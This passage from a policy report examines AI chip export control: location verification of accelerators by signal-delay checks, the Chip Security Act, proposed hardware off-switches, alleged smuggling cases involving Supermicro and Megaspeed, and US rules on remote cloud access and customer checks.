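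The Mellanox decision still affected the other levers. Nvidia came to own both the accelerators and the network that joins them, so it could build in a limit on cluster size more easily than two separate companies could. SAMR's interoperability condition works against such a limit, since it requires Mellanox's equipment to work with other companies' accelerators, including Chinese ones.

Aguirre thinks integration could make reporting rules harder to enforce, because a company that makes its own inputs leaves fewer public records of buying them, but it may also make strict security standards easier to meet. He says both effects need more research, and the merger cases offer little help because nobody has measured compliance before and after a deal.

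SAMR's conditions on how Nvidia sells, supplies and connects its products have lasted more than six years, and SAMR may appoint trustees to check compliance. A merger agency could go further and use similar conditions to make a chip company keep records of its buyers or report large resales. That would stretch competition law, which in most countries allows only remedies for harm to competition, and it would bind only companies that wanted a merger.

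## Who can build tracking into chips

Merger conditions bind only the companies involved. A government that wants to know where exported accelerators are could instead require each chip to report its location for as long as it works, whoever owns it. The chip's designer has to add this function, so having a dominant supplier makes the requirement easier to introduce. An agreement with Nvidia alone would have covered about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity shipped in late 2025.

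Location verification is the hardware-enabled mechanism closest to becoming law. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made an early case for it. The paper argues that regulators could use location data to find missing chips and decide where to send investigators. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, who says US export officials have no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first sale abroad.

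### How a chip shows where it is

The leading method measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and come back:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against a matching public key, which the designer recorded at manufacture.
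4. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number shows that the answer is fresh. The distance follows from the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200,000 km per second:

distance ≤ 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply returns after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark.

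The true distance is usually shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose a chip is 400 km from the landmark, connects through 600 km of cable and takes a millisecond to answer. The round trip lasts 7 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 700 km. A quick answer is therefore good evidence that a chip is near the landmark, but a chip that answers slowly could be near or far.

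How quickly a chip must reply depends on the landmark's location. A chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a landmark there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule out China. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical commentary, gives a range of 39 to 500 landmark servers for a worldwide system, taken from research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

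CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared signal-delay checks with inspections in person, by post and by video, with inventory software, and with other ways of locating a device, such as satellite positioning. Only signal-delay checks and physical inspections met all four of its criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

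They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and signal-delay checks. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signal-delay checks. Because this result held across so many scenarios, it is fairly good evidence about relative cost, but it can't show how many smuggled chips a real system would find. CSET expects the signal-delay checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks the debate has given too little attention to their shortcomings.

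### Keys, firmware, servers and records

A working system needs four things, and the designer has a natural monopoly over only two of them.

| What the system needs | Who can provide it | What ten designers would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A secret key in each chip | The designer, with its manufacturers | Ten ways of creating and storing keys |
| Firmware that answers the landmark | The designer, though the chip's operator installs it | Ten programs to write, test and update |
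| Landmark servers | A designer, a government or an independent operator | One shared network, if all ten use the same message format |
| A record of where each chip should be | Whoever has responsibility for the chip | Ten sets of sales records to combine |

The key usually sits in a secure enclave, a part of the chip that the main operating system can't read. R Street points out that some chips covered by export controls have no such enclave. Designers of those chips would have to redesign them or use another method, such as inspections.

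CSET also considered where to put the signing function. Software is the cheapest option and the least secure. Dedicated circuitry is the most secure, but a designer can't add it to chips it has already sold. R Street reports that CSET settled on firmware as a compromise. This approach requires the designer's cooperation, because a chip normally accepts only firmware that its designer has approved.

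Ten designers would therefore duplicate the work on keys and firmware, but in practice fewer companies matter. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon shipped 97 per cent of the capacity of the five designers that Voronoi ranked for the last quarter of 2025. The fifth, Huawei, is out of Washington's reach however few American designers there are. A government could probably deal with the four American companies if it could deal with one.

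Responsibility for recording each chip's intended location is harder to divide. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches it on, and an accurate location reading is useless if nobody knows where the chip should be. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for each chip even when it changes hands. That body could be the designer, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that an independent operator, certified by the bureau, run the servers, because a company that both sells the chips and checks on them has a conflict of interest.

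That recommendation deliberately gives up some of the convenience of an integrated supplier. If Nvidia made the chips, ran the landmarks and kept the records, the system would be easier to build, but officials would again rely on Nvidia's word.

Outsiders may eventually need less help from the designer to track chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but the tests were small. A national system would have to tell millions of nearly identical chips apart.

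### What chip companies already do

Google has the easiest task because it designs its chips, runs their firmware and controls its own data centres, so it can track chips there without asking anybody. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already did this for security reasons. However, tracking chips for its own use is different from proving their location to a regulator. Customers now also install TPUs in their own buildings, so Google will need some of the same arrangements as Nvidia.

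Nvidia mostly loses control of its chips when it first sells them. Engineers have demonstrated checks on Nvidia's H100 that use signal delay to estimate a chip's location, so at least some older accelerators can support tracking without new circuitry. Demonstrating these checks with a cooperative owner is still much easier than applying them to every buyer.

In 2025 Nvidia launched its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which it presented as an optional tool for customers to monitor the health and location of their GPUs. The customers who choose to install tracking software are those least likely to be hiding something. By November 2026 Fleet Intelligence was running on more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026). That is under 2 per cent of the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026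 alone. It is also fewer than the 450,000 advanced chips that, by one estimate Tavenner cites, smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025.

Nvidia made some of this compulsory on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require certain overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips were, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). AiSeek adds that new cloud customers outside the United States will have to use security tools, that Nvidia will inspect some sites after delivery, and that it is creating a chief compliance officer post. Huang appeared before a Senate committee three days after the announcement. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* notes that he was preparing for questions about how Nvidia's chips had reached China when the company made the announcement.

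The episode supports the argument for a dominant supplier better than most. Nvidia could require tracking by contract, without waiting for Congress, because a new cloud company has few other places to buy comparable accelerators. If ten designers sold equally good chips, a customer who disliked tracking could buy from one that didn't require it, and each designer would fear losing sales by being first. But Nvidia had been dominant for years and acted when Congress was about to question its chief executive, so political pressure was probably its motive.

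Lawmakers also heard conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking was feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed a bill on chip tracking, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his interview from MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

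Foster wants the bill to pass, and only he has described these conversations, but his account is plausible because Nvidia already runs a location service. The association's statement could also be true. The association represents many chip companies, and a requirement that is easy for Nvidia may be hard for a member whose chips lack a secure enclave. In the trade press, Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* is also more optimistic than the association and describes the methods as mature. But Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill fits poorly with how companies build, deploy and move chips.

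### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original version required "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

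The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site also count. Newsroom America lists company attestations and signals from the chip as other options. One method is enough, and the Commerce Department decides which one.

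Commerce would have a year from enactment, up from 180 days in the original bill, to impose the requirement on chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines and wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear verification.

The committee's text requires the chosen mechanism to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", which could matter more than the deadline. If companies persuaded Commerce that signal-delay checks weren't yet feasible on that date, the department might settle for audits or attestations. The law's strength could therefore depend on whether Foster is right about what Nvidia can already do.

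The bill regulates products, so it would apply equally to Nvidia, AMD and a start-up. American designers therefore wouldn't have to worry about losing customers to an American rival that doesn't track its chips, though they could still lose them to Huawei.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three chip measures, including this one, to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months. As of 4 December, neither chamber had voted on the final text, which congressional leaders expected to release within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more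 than half a century. If the president signed this year's bill in late December with the House committee's text in it, Commerce's deadline would fall in late December 2027.

### Back doors and kill switches

Foreign buyers need to trust that a tracking function does nothing else, and China's government has publicly expressed doubts. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

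A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote that its chips contained no kill switches or spyware either and never should. He argued that a built-in way to shut chips down would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say so, since it was trying to resume H20 sales to customers whose government had just accused the company of spying.

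Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a location check is much narrower than a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the software would confirm a chip's approximate region without showing what models it trains or what data it processes. It adds that operators already collect more revealing data, such as each GPU's power use and temperature. This is a good answer for the current technology, since signing a random number doesn't give anyone the power to switch a chip off.

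It is a weaker answer to questions about what might come later. IAPS suggested in 2024 that, once other on-chip mechanisms existed, regulators might remotely lock or slow down chips in places where they are prohibited. A buyer in Beijing who read that proposal could reasonably ask whether firmware that now responds to a landmark server could someday do more. That depends on the designer and the government that regulates it.

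In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the three measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Compulsory tracking could give Chinese companies another reason to choose Huawei, and may worry buyers in countries that have no dispute with Washington. Having one dominant American designer makes this problem worse, because foreign suspicion of that company affects most of the world's accelerators.

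### Mechanisms that limit what a chip can do

Researchers have proposed functions far stronger than location checks, and two of the proposals differ mainly in where they put the control.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks throughout each accelerator. Each block performs a simple but necessary part of the chip's work. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero operations. It generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, who signs it to create a licence. The block checks the licence and increases its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working, and so does the chip.

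A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Trust is a bigger obstacle than chip space, because the manufacturer would build the public key into the circuit, and whoever held the matching private key would decide which chips kept running. Petrie leaves open who would hold it, which could be a national regulator or several countries that have to agree.

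*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the control in a separate "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, sealed with the chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure. It could certify, for example, that a company trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, such as a maximum cluster size. The owner or a group of states might set the rules.

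Their design is meant to answer the Chinese objection by being entirely open source, including the security processor, so that anyone could inspect it. The processor could also require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if the owner didn't install it. Governments could then adapt the rules to new risks, but whoever controls the updates would have continuing power over every chip already sold.

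Either design could make the number of chip designers less important. Petrie says designers could add the security blocks in the same way as the other circuit blocks they license. Petrie and colleagues want a standardised guarantee processor that different designers could use. Each designer would still have to test it with its own chips, but wouldn't have to invent it. Some of the work is under way because customers want hardware encryption to protect their models and data. Amazon, for instance, is working on network cards that would encrypt all the traffic between its servers.

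Neither proposal is close to use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) collected 20 mechanisms from the literature since 2022 and rated each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Where sources disagreed, he took the more cautious rating. The table gives his ratings for five ways of monitoring how people use computing power, along with the party best placed to run each.

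| Mechanism | Best placed to run it | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Cloud company | Currently deployable |
| Recognising AI training from usage patterns | Cloud company | Currently deployable where the cloud company cooperates |
| Checking customers' identity | Cloud company | Near-term |
| Monitoring electricity use | Data centre or power supplier | Currently deployable for rough detection |
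| Counting operations on the chip | Chip designer | Requires research and development |

Most of the tracking methods governments could use soon depend on the companies that host chips. One classifier recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though researchers haven't systematically tested such tools on customers who try to disguise their work. Of the five methods, counting operations on the chip needs the most help from chip designers and is the least ready. The H100 already counts operations, but Ansari notes that its counters were meant for finding faults, and thinks they would suit domestic rules for cooperative companies better than a treaty between rivals.

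Ansari finds that, across the whole list, the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature. He would accept hardware that shows signs of tampering, which is roughly the standard for nuclear inspections, rather than require hardware that is tamper-proof.

The time needed to build tracking into chips is a serious problem for plans that rely on today's concentrated supply chain. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and another 4 years to spread them widely enough. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If Huawei grows as quickly as Epoch AI's optimistic scenario projects, there will be a large supply of chips without the mechanisms by then.

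### May rival designers agree on a common feature?

Chip designers could save time by agreeing on a security feature, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua briefly discuss this in *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). They think companies could structure an agreement on security features for AI accelerators to avoid competition concerns, but that a badly structured one might exclude new entrants.

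Competition law generally lets competitors agree on technical standards. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a standard as normally harmless if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can get the technology on fair terms. All of these conditions suit a tracking feature well except voluntary compliance, because buyers who wanted to avoid tracking would choose a designer that had left it out. Companies that agreed to make tracking compulsory for one another would need a stronger justification, such as a security benefit they couldn't get in a less restrictive way.

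An American case shows what Belfield and Hua's warning could mean. Around 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited new members to a fire-safety association to vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the main company behind the campaign could not escape antitrust liability by claiming that it was petitioning the government. Established chip designers could similarly use a tracking standard against rivals by insisting on a type of enclave that only they have, or by charging rivals for patents on the standard.

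Whoever runs the landmark servers and keeps the location records can also see who buys a designer's chips, how many they buy and where they put them, so AMD would be right to object if Nvidia ran the system for both companies. CSET's independent operator would solve this problem as well as the conflict of interest.

A law like the Chip Security Act would make most of the agreement unnecessary, since each company would be following the law. The mechanism Commerce chooses could then exclude some companies. CSET recommends letting each company choose its own method at first and imposing a common one, if at all, after a trial period. This would protect designers that can't yet do signal-delay checks, but delay the shared network that would save small companies the most money.

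If each designer spends $20 million on keys and firmware and $30 million on its own landmark network (both figures are invented), one that sells 5 million chips spends $10 a chip. A start-up that sells 50,000 spends $1,000 a chip, or 5 per cent of the price of a $20,000 accelerator. If the two share one network and split its cost in proportion to the chips each sells, the start-up's cost falls to about $406 a chip. It could fall further if the start-up licensed a ready-made security block, as it already licenses its network port, from a company that doesn't compete with it.

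## Sellers, server makers and clouds: where chips are tracked or lost

The records used for location checks are simple at first, because TSMC makes most accelerators and a handful of companies order them. After packaging, the chips pass to a much larger number of server makers, distributors, resellers and cloud companies.

### Two routes from factory to user

Nvidia sells most of its accelerators to server makers, which sell the finished servers, often through a reseller. Google has kept most of its TPUs and rents out their computing power. For each route, the table shows who has the chip and who knows about it.

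| Stage | Chip sold through a server maker and reseller | Chip kept by its designer and rented out |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the packaging plant | Server maker takes the chip; designer keeps the serial number and order | Designer takes the chip, sometimes through a design partner |
| Server assembly | Server maker knows which server the chip went into | Contract assembler has the chip; designer keeps the records |
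| Resale | Reseller may be the only company that knows the next buyer | No resale |
| Installation | Operator has the server; designer may not know the address | Designer has the server in its own data centre |
| Use | Operator knows who rents the chip; designer usually doesn't | Designer knows who rents the chip |
| Disposal | Operator can sell the server without telling the designer | Designer decides whether to scrap or sell it |

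A chip's record can go wrong each time the chip changes hands. If this happened to 2 per cent of records at each handover, a figure chosen only for illustration, 20,000 chips in every million would have a wrong record after one handover and about 78,000 after four. Deliberate diversion doesn't follow this arithmetic, since one dishonest reseller can divert a whole shipment, but a longer chain has more points at which a dishonest reseller could be involved.

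Many chips fall between the two routes. CoreWeave, for example, buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out from its own data centres, so it has the same custody of its chips as Google does, but it did not design them.

For a government, the main advantage of renting is that a cloud company can close an account in minutes, while a smuggled accelerator keeps working until it wears out. This is a good argument for Barnett's proposal to steer small buyers towards renting. But a customer can use rented chips without moving them, so a location check on a rented chip in Malaysia would find it where it should be, whoever was using it. The customer can also copy a trained model out of the data centre, and would keep that copy after the account was closed.

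### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024.

Owners rarely publish inventories, so Epoch AI starts with its estimates of how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold. It then divides those chips among buyers using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' research and its own study of large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The other amounts are calculated from that total.

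| Owner | Share, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 5 million |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 46% | 9 million |
| Chinese companies | 5% | 1 million |
| Everyone else | 24% | 5 million |

The dataset covers only five chip designers and misses the custom chips that Meta and Microsoft have deployed, so the five companies' real share is probably a little higher. Epoch AI also leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the 5 per cent figure understates what China can use.

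OpenAI and Anthropic rent rather than own almost all the computing power they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Officials who wanted to follow the largest training runs could therefore learn a lot from these cloud providers.

Akimitsu's index for cloud hosting, 1,410, measured revenue from all cloud services. An index of chip ownership is similar. Google contributes 625 points. The other four each own more than China's 5 per cent and no more than Google, so together they contribute between about 530 and 800. If no smaller owner has more than 5 per cent, the total is between roughly 1,150 and 1,570, below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The index by country is at least 5,000, because American companies own at least 71 per cent.

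US regulators could cover most of the world's AI computing capacity with inventories from five companies, all under US law, and compare them with the chip designers' sales records. They would have to count carefully, because a 1 per cent error in those inventories amounts to about 140,000 H100-equivalents, which is as large as some estimates of a year's smuggling.

Capacity outside the five also grew, even though its share of the world total fell from 37 to 29 per cent in those seven quarters. It would have shrunk only if the world total had grown by less than 28 per cent. Epoch AI finds that quarterly shipments double about every nine months, a fivefold increase over the period. If the installed total grew at a similar rate, capacity outside the five nearly quadrupled. It is now almost 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than fifty clusters of the size at the top of Barnett's range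 for training a frontier model.

### Where diverted chips left the chain

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. They were a senior vice-president who sat on the company's board, a company sales manager in Taiwan and an outside broker. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant.

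According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. If each accelerator cost $40,000, including its share of the server, those servers held about 13,000 accelerators. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

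The alleged diversion happened between the server maker and its customer, so perfect records at TSMC and Nvidia would not have revealed it. The server maker audited the customer's site and the Commerce Department inspected it, but prosecutors say the defendants set out to deceive both. Physical inspection was one of only two tracking methods that met all of CSET's criteria. If the allegations are true, inspections are less secure than that rating suggests, at least when an insider at the seller helps the buyer.

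Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed, a small Singapore cloud company, in 2024 on suspicion that it was routing Nvidia chips to China, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has announced no charges. Much of the press reporting on the case comes from unnamed officials.

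*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. Nvidia says the government never sent it an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a supplier needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Singapore asked Washington for help that September and says it got little. For more than a year, nobody combined the US government's suspicions, Nvidia's sales records and Singapore's authority over Megaspeed.

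Nvidia's dominance made little difference, although it gave investigators one obvious company to question. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee say Huang could not recall, or did not know, how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks Nvidia had made. He had prepared a statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed diverted nothing to China. The committee's senior Democrat says Huang accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, after previously denying it. Mollman and Feldman report that two days later he told the Senate he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

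Other chips may have reached Chinese companies without any smuggling. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era system of worldwide chip controls, which left it unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed licences. Quartz (2026) relays a Reuters report on whether subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May 2026 the department confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement still covered such subsidiaries wherever they operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The weak point was the sale, where the seller decides whether the buyer needs a licence.

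### How many chips have gone missing?

Estimates of the total differ widely, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI cites Grunewald and Fist's highly uncertain estimate that smugglers shipped over 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Tavenner cites a figure of 450,000 advanced chips for 2024 and 2025 combined. Patel and colleagues measured power instead, and put restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts by November 2026. At the ratio used earlier for data centres, 10,000 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts, this is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and more if many of the chips are recent.

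If the highest estimate is right, smuggling has more than doubled the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025. That would still be only about a tenth of what the five American companies had, and Epoch AI also doubts that smuggling could come close to closing the gap. The losses are therefore tolerable for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but much more serious for one that hopes to verify a treaty by counting chips, since a million unrecorded accelerators could supply ten very large training clusters.

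### When renting a chip counts as exporting it

Until recently a Chinese company could rent chips that it could not lawfully import. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export licensing, advised that providing computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, and repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Tang and Tran call cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Scott refers to reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

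A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It concerns data centres that serve companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. Serving such companies triggers a licence requirement only above a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in the chip export rules. There are three ways to trigger it:

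- a supplier ships advanced chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that provides more than this amount to covered companies;
- a data centre that already has the chips starts providing more than this amount;
- a data centre was already doing so before the rule, in which case the operator has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 H100s, or 300 of Microsoft's Maia 200. A site of that size draws under a megawatt, far too little for satellites to detect. By the arithmetic in the MIRI draft treaty, 760 H100s running at full speed would in about seven weeks perform as much computation as was used to train DeepSeek-V3. In practice the run would take longer, but the threshold still leaves covered companies enough computing power to train a capable model.

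The limit applies to each data centre, not to each customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as one system, count together. Separate companies' data centres normally wouldn't, so a customer could stay under the limit at each of several clouds while exceeding it overall, and none of those clouds would know. Only a regulator that collected records from all of them could calculate the total, which would be easier with a few large clouds than with hundreds of small ones.

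The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Officials will decide licence applications case by case.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with US headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports them. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

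The exemption takes advantage of concentrated ownership. The US government gets regular data on a few large American companies and focuses its licensing officers on everyone else.

### What the rule asks of cloud companies

The bureau can't see who logs in to a data centre in Johor, so the rule depends on suppliers and operators finding out. Data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Exporters' liability depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability and can't be avoided by ignoring warning signs. To protect itself, Nvidia reportedly demanded that foreign clouds earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. This is a crude test, because a cloud company that earned 40 per cent of its revenue in China would pass however many chips its Chinese customers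 used.

A cloud company knows how much computing power each account uses because it bills for that use. It is less likely to know who ultimately owns the customer. To apply the recommender exemption, it would also need to know what the customer runs, since an online shop could use the same chips to recommend products or to train a language model.

The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. It seems not to cover a chip sold and installed inside the United States, even if a Chinese company rents it, although one passage refers to data centres "wherever located". The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would address such rentals more directly. It would let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote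 Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

Morrison Foerster says the bureau made significant but contestable claims in the November rule about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies remotely. If those claims hold up, cloud companies that relied on the 2009 advice may have been breaking the law.

### Proposals for checking customers

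Governments have tried several versions of customer checks at clouds, which officials call "know your customer" after the rules for banks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 would have treated some foreign training runs as a warning sign. For customers from most countries, a cloud company that helped train a sufficiently advanced model would have risked liability for aiding a violation if the customer then exported the model. The US government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

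The January 2026 rule on H200 sales made the checks part of the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer is a cloud company, the applicant must also verify that nobody will transfer models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without the bureau's authorisation, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Customers who rent chips can take a trained model away. This requirement addresses that weakness, but would be hard to enforce once the customer has a copy.

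Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects cloud companies to need customer verification and records of individual transactions under the act. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* says such legislation would probably restrict adversaries but also limit AI development in the United States. The burden on ordinary customers would depend on where Congress or the bureau set the threshold. A check starting at 760 H100s affects few users, while a check on every account would reach students and small businesses.

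### Would the biggest clouds become regulators?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers while building or funding competing models. A law requiring them to vet customers would give them a respectable reason to ask rivals what they are training and when. They could also decide doubtful cases in whatever way suited their own business.

Even a cloud company with no rival to hurt would treat customers unevenly. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a customer has a hidden Chinese owner, and that being caught serving such a customer would cost it $200 million. The expected cost is $2 million, so it would refuse a customer worth $1 million a year in profit and keep one worth $5 million, although the larger customer could do more harm. Banks facing a similar problem have sometimes closed the accounts of whole groups of customers because checking them cost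 more than they were worth.

The best reply is that cloud companies should collect facts and leave the decisions to officials. The November rule partly works this way, because a cloud company that finds a covered customer can apply for a licence instead of judging the risk itself. Officials could also limit what cloud companies may ask for. Identity, ownership and quantity are enough to apply the threshold, so a cloud company would need to examine a customer's work only if the customer claimed the recommender exemption. CSET proposed independent auditors for location records, and they could also check claims to this exemption so that Google would not have to inspect a competitor's models. Customers refused by mistake would need a quick appeal, but the licensing backlog at Commerce makes that hard to promise.

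Having many small clouds wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because a small operator with one large Chinese customer has more to lose from an honest check than Microsoft does. If there are many clouds, a customer whom one treats unfairly can go to another, but so can a customer whom the first cloud was right to refuse.

Customer checks may also reduce the number of cloud companies. If a compliance team costs $2 million a year, that is 10 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 million and a trivial share for Amazon. The licence requirement for the five countries adds to this effect, because a Malaysian cloud company must now wait for Washington's approval to receive chips in Malaysia, while an American competitor can receive the same chips there once its supplier has promised to report them.

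## Open instruction sets and chips designed outside US reach

Licences and customer checks work because a buyer has to deal with a company that answers to a government. But anyone may use RISC-V (pronounced "risk five") free of charge and without dealing with anyone. It is a set of processor commands that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2011. Chinese companies are adopting it quickly, and some members of Congress fear that it will let China design chips that the US government can't block.

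### Instruction set, design and factory process

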